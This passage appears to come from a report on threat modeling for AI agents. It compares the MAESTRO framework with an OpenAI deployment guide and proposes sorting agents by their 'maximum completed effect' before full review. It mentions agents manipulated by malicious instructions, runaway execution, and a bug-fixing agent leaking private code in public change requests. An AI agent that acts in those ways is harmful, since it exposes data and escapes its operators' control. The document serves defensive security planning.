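MAESTRO is a threat-modeling framework for AI agents, published by the Cloud Security Alliance. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, presents it as a way for security engineers, researchers and developers to find and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Reviewers go through an agent layer by layer and then consider threats that cross layers. IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling* describes the original seven layers:

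- the underlying model
- the data it uses
- the software framework around it
- the infrastructure it runs on
- evaluation and monitoring
- security and compliance
- the wider collection of agents, tools and users

For the bug-fixing agent, the infrastructure layer would be the natural place to ask what the test key can do. Data-flow labels are less useful for this because they describe information rather than permissions. Version 2.0 of MAESTRO has ten layers in three groups, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. More layers may prompt more useful questions, but they also make a review longer, and even the shorter version had trouble keeping up with deployment. Leath and Huang (2026) observe in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that companies already have agents in production but not the threat models for them.

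OpenAI's guide, published in August 2026, is for the executives who decide which agents a company may deploy. It ends with seven first actions:

- Keep an inventory of agents, with an owner for each.
- Rank agents by the harm they could do.
- Before giving an agent more reach, write down how it could fail or be abused.
- Limit each agent's access to its task, and require an independent check before actions such as payments.
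- Test the safeguards with malicious instructions and improper tool calls.
- Review an agent again when its tools, data, autonomy or environment changes.
- Make sure that security staff can see what an agent did and stop it.

The guide covers several weaknesses that the short rules miss. Its questions include what limits the damage if an agent makes a mistake, as well as if someone manipulates it, and its list of failures to test for includes runaway execution. It also recommends testing the safeguards, which is harder to do by rote than filling in a form.

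One of its most useful ideas is the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone or something else must decide. OpenAI's example agent is allowed to propose a change to a private repository but not to merge it, so a bad proposal does little harm. The bug-fixing agent can't merge changes either, but its change requests are public. If a request contains private code, the code leaks as soon as the agent opens the request, and a maintainer can't undo the leak by rejecting the change later.

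Neither framework comes with evidence that it works. OpenAI's guide reports no results from companies that followed it, and no published study appears to show that teams using MAESTRO find more threats or have fewer incidents than teams using another method. Much of the advice is probably sound, because it rests on established principles such as least privilege. But a company that completes all seven of OpenAI's actions still won't know how much safer its agents are. The insurance claims data for organizations with Cyber Essentials are flawed, but they are better evidence than either framework has.

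### Sorting agents before reviewing them

A company with many agents can't give each one several days of review, but it could use a short question to decide which agents need the longer methods. The trifecta is a poor choice because it flags nearly every agent. A question about consequential actions is more promising, since the ability to execute tools largely determined the damage scores in the AI Risk Quadrant. The company could use OpenAI's maximum completed effect and ask, "What is the worst thing this agent can finish before anyone else has to agree?"

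Suppose a company has 100 agents, and 25 of them can complete a consequential action on their own. The question takes about 10 minutes per agent, or roughly two working days in all. Reviewing one agent with both OWASP's list and a data-flow analysis takes three days, as in the illustration:

- review every agent: 100 × 3 = 300 days
- sort first, then review 25: 2 + 25 × 3 = 77 days

The other 75 agents still need the trifecta test, because even an agent that only answers questions can leak private data. If nearly every agent can take consequential actions, the company can rank them by the worst effect each could have and start at the top.

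The savings depend on sorting the agents correctly, which requires looking for stray credentials like the one at PocketOS and sorting again when an agent's tools change.

The company can also check its sorting by fully reviewing a random sample of the agents it set aside. If one in ten of them is actually dangerous, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those is roughly:

- 5 agents: 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%
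- 15 agents: 1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 79%

Reviewing 15 more agents takes another 45 days, which brings the total to 122 days, well under half the time needed to review all the agents.
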